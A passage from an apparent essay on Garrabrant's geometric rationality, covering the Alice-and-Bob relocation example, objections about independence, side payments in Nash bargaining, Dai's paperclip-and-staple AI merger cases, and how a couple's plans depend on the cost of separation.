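One critic thought the example didn't threaten independence. The couple could treat "Atlanta after no offer" and "Atlanta after an offer" as different outcomes and give them different utilities. For instance, the couple's utility function could follow Bob's preferences if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't. The couple would then maximize expected utility by taking the job if the offer came and going to Atlanta if it didn't. The critic found this cleaner because what an agent cares about would no longer depend on its own beliefs.

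This function produces the right plan for an 80% chance of an offer. But Garrabrant's couple wants Boston as its fallback when the chance is below one in nine, and under a fixed function the odds of an offer can't affect which city is better if no offer comes. We would need a new function for each probability. The critic might accept that and say that the couple ought not to change its fallback with the odds, but that would be arguing against geometric rationality instead of showing that it fits the standard theory.

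The new outcomes also conflict with Pareto indifference, because neither Alice nor Bob cares whether an offer came, once we fix where they live. On Gustafsson's principle for individuating outcomes, whether we may separate the two Atlantas depends on what a rational agent could care about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects that limit. He imagines someone who irrationally prefers one of two such outcomes and would pay to get it, and he thinks we shouldn't insist that this person's utility function give both the same value. But his view doesn't help the critic much, because if the couple is only an arrangement between Alice and Bob, neither of them would pay for one Atlanta over the other.

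### Compensating Alice

Another critic said that Bob should pay Alice to live in Boston if the job falls through, much as Ben could pay Ana to accept the flat near his work. If some payment would leave both Bob and Alice better off than they would be in Atlanta, choosing Atlanta would be wasteful.

Garrabrant agreed that partners who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the total at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He had deliberately chosen a decision so large that adequate compensation might not be possible. His example therefore works only if the partners lack the money to compensate each other, or if money can't make up for living in the wrong city.

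*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* examines how side payments change bargaining. Suppose two people have to divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, Nash's rule gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If they can also pay each other, Bob should cash in all the tokens and give Alice half of the billion dollars. In general, if both value money linearly and have enough of it to cover any change, Nash's rule maximizes the total gain and splits it equally, as does Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

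A commenter doubted that half a billion dollars was fair to Bob, because that amount ignores his far better exchange rate. The reply was that his rate was a matter of luck and that there would be nothing to divide without Alice's agreement, but that if he had paid to get the rate, he should recover his costs first. Another commenter objected that utilities are private. The author answered that a suitable auction gives people a reason to reveal what something is worth to them, at least if they all have enough money to bid.

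Such payments would remove the odd effect of California for Alice and Bob. Boston would be the fallback regardless of the chance of an offer, and that chance could affect only how much Bob paid. According to the essay, subagents without money might also trade influence over future decisions, as the people served by Critch's robot do when they bet with their weights.

### A preference or a decision rule

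The same critic of Alice's treatment also objected to calling any of this a preference. The critic granted that groups may have good reasons to use an inefficient or inconsistent rule, such as a lack of information or the need to keep people honest, but thought it should be called a collective decision rule and given an established name like Nash bargaining, so that nobody mistakes it for a rival theory of rationality. On this view, Harsanyi proved that only a weighted sum can count as a group's preferences.

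Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this by itself, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence. Garrabrant replied by asking what the difference is between Bob and the couple, if Bob can have preferences and the couple can't. He had used a married couple only because it makes the wish for fairness easy to see, and he thinks one person can reasonably treat their own desires the same way.

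If neither Alice nor Bob wants fairness for its own sake, then for their marriage "rule" seems the better word. But a person who thinks about their competing desires may endorse a fair compromise among them, and then fairness is one of the things that person wants.

The geometric rule's recommendation also depends on who counts as a single agent. In the December 2025 exposition, two teams that each use the rule internally bargain with each other. The result generally differs from what all the members would reach in a single bargain, because each team measures its gain relative to what it could achieve as a team without the other. If Bob is himself made up of several drives, the result therefore generally depends on whether those drives bargain with Alice directly or Bob bargains with her as one agent.

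### Paperclips, staples and a coin

The idea that subagents might want to form an agent that violates independence is older than Garrabrant's posts. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this work, but someone then has to make sure the managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit artificial intelligences (AIs) better than companies, since two AIs could build a third to pursue both their goals.

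Less than two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai described a case where this fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. They can't both succeed, but both could fail, for instance in a destructive war. Suppose a merged AI would have a 51% chance of success with paperclips and a 49% chance with staples. If it maximizes the sum of the two utilities, it will always make paperclips. The staple maker can predict this, so it won't merge.

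Each might agree to a merged AI that picked a goal by tossing a fair coin. Their chances of success would then be 25.5% and 24.5%. But the merged AI would insist on the toss only if it preferred the toss to both of its possible results, and no expected-utility maximizer has that preference. Garrabrant's rule ranks the toss first because a fair coin gives the highest product of the two chances.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested that the two AIs toss the coin before the new AI is built. Both AIs hand over their power, a coin they both trust picks a winner, and someone builds an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. That AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so Dai's case doesn't show that the resulting AI must violate the axioms. The violation is in the arrangement, which ranks the toss above either result.

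Both AIs have to hand over their power before the toss, because otherwise the loser would back out, as Ngo feared with the cake. The odds also have to reflect the AIs' relative strength, as another commenter noted. If the paperclip maker had a 30% chance of success in a war, it would need at least a 59% chance of winning the toss.

In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe, and each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and trying a combination uses up a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. If they stay separate, each tries its guess, with an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected value of 1.35, and would try neither because that is less than 2. So they refuse to merge. Critch and Russell's robot would avoid this problem, because it evaluates each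 party's prospects using that party's own beliefs.

### When Bob could leave

Ana and Ben, the couple with uneven incomes, also let more than the present affect their choices, but good luck has the opposite effect from the one it has for Alice and Bob. Ana gets more in ordinary years because she was rich, whereas Bob gets less after a rejection because he might have been in California.

The weights also change at different times. Alice's weight rises when the couple learns that Bob has a chance of the job, and stays the same whether or not he gets it. Ana's weight rises only when she is rich and could do better by leaving. An offer would similarly raise Bob's weight if he could go to California alone.

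*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* credits Garrabrant with the example of economies, which resemble Bob's case more closely. Someone who prepares for a flood is better placed if it comes and worse placed if it doesn't, as Bob is with his job. But this person gave up influence in the case without a flood by spending money, and nobody had to agree on what was fair. The essay says that economies become more capable over time despite having no fixed utility function. It also says it has no mathematical explanation of how an economy could protect itself from thieves and invaders. Alice and Bob have a smaller version of the same problem, since their plan works only if they both keep to it.

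After a rejection, Bob has reason to reconsider, because he agreed to Atlanta in exchange for California and now knows he won't get California. Ben keeps paying Ana because he will need her help again. But Alice and Bob are choosing a home for life, so no later decision about where to live can reward Bob for going along with this one, and only the marriage itself can keep him to the agreement.

Suppose the utilities in the table are for living in each place together, and that separation would cost Bob some amount c. Alone in Boston he would get 0.5 − c, and with Alice in Atlanta he gets 0.1. He therefore goes to Atlanta only if c is at least 0.4, which is the whole difference between the two cities for him. If Alice would lose enough by separating to follow him anywhere, and the zeros of the utility scales stay where they were, the best plan they can sustain depends on c as follows:

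| Cost of separation to Bob | If he gets the offer | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | California, but Atlanta about 13% of the time | Atlanta |
| From 0.4 to 0.9 | California | Atlanta |
| Below 0.4 | California | Boston |

In the middle row, the threat to leave rules out the strange plan of sometimes refusing the job, because Bob would go to California without Alice. In the bottom row, it also rules out the concession that Garrabrant's example is about. A coin toss between Boston and Atlanta wouldn't preserve part of that concession, because Bob would leave whenever the coin landed on Atlanta.

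"Anywhere" is a strong condition for Alice too. She gets 0.2 in California and would get 0.6 in Atlanta, minus the utility she loses by separating, so she goes with Bob only if that loss is at least 0.4.

In the post about video games, Garrabrant says one could argue for playing even more than his formula recommends, because the parts of the person in other worlds aren't there to enforce their preferences. Likewise, the Bob who got the job benefits from the agreement in his own world, but he can't make the Bob who didn't get it move to Atlanta.
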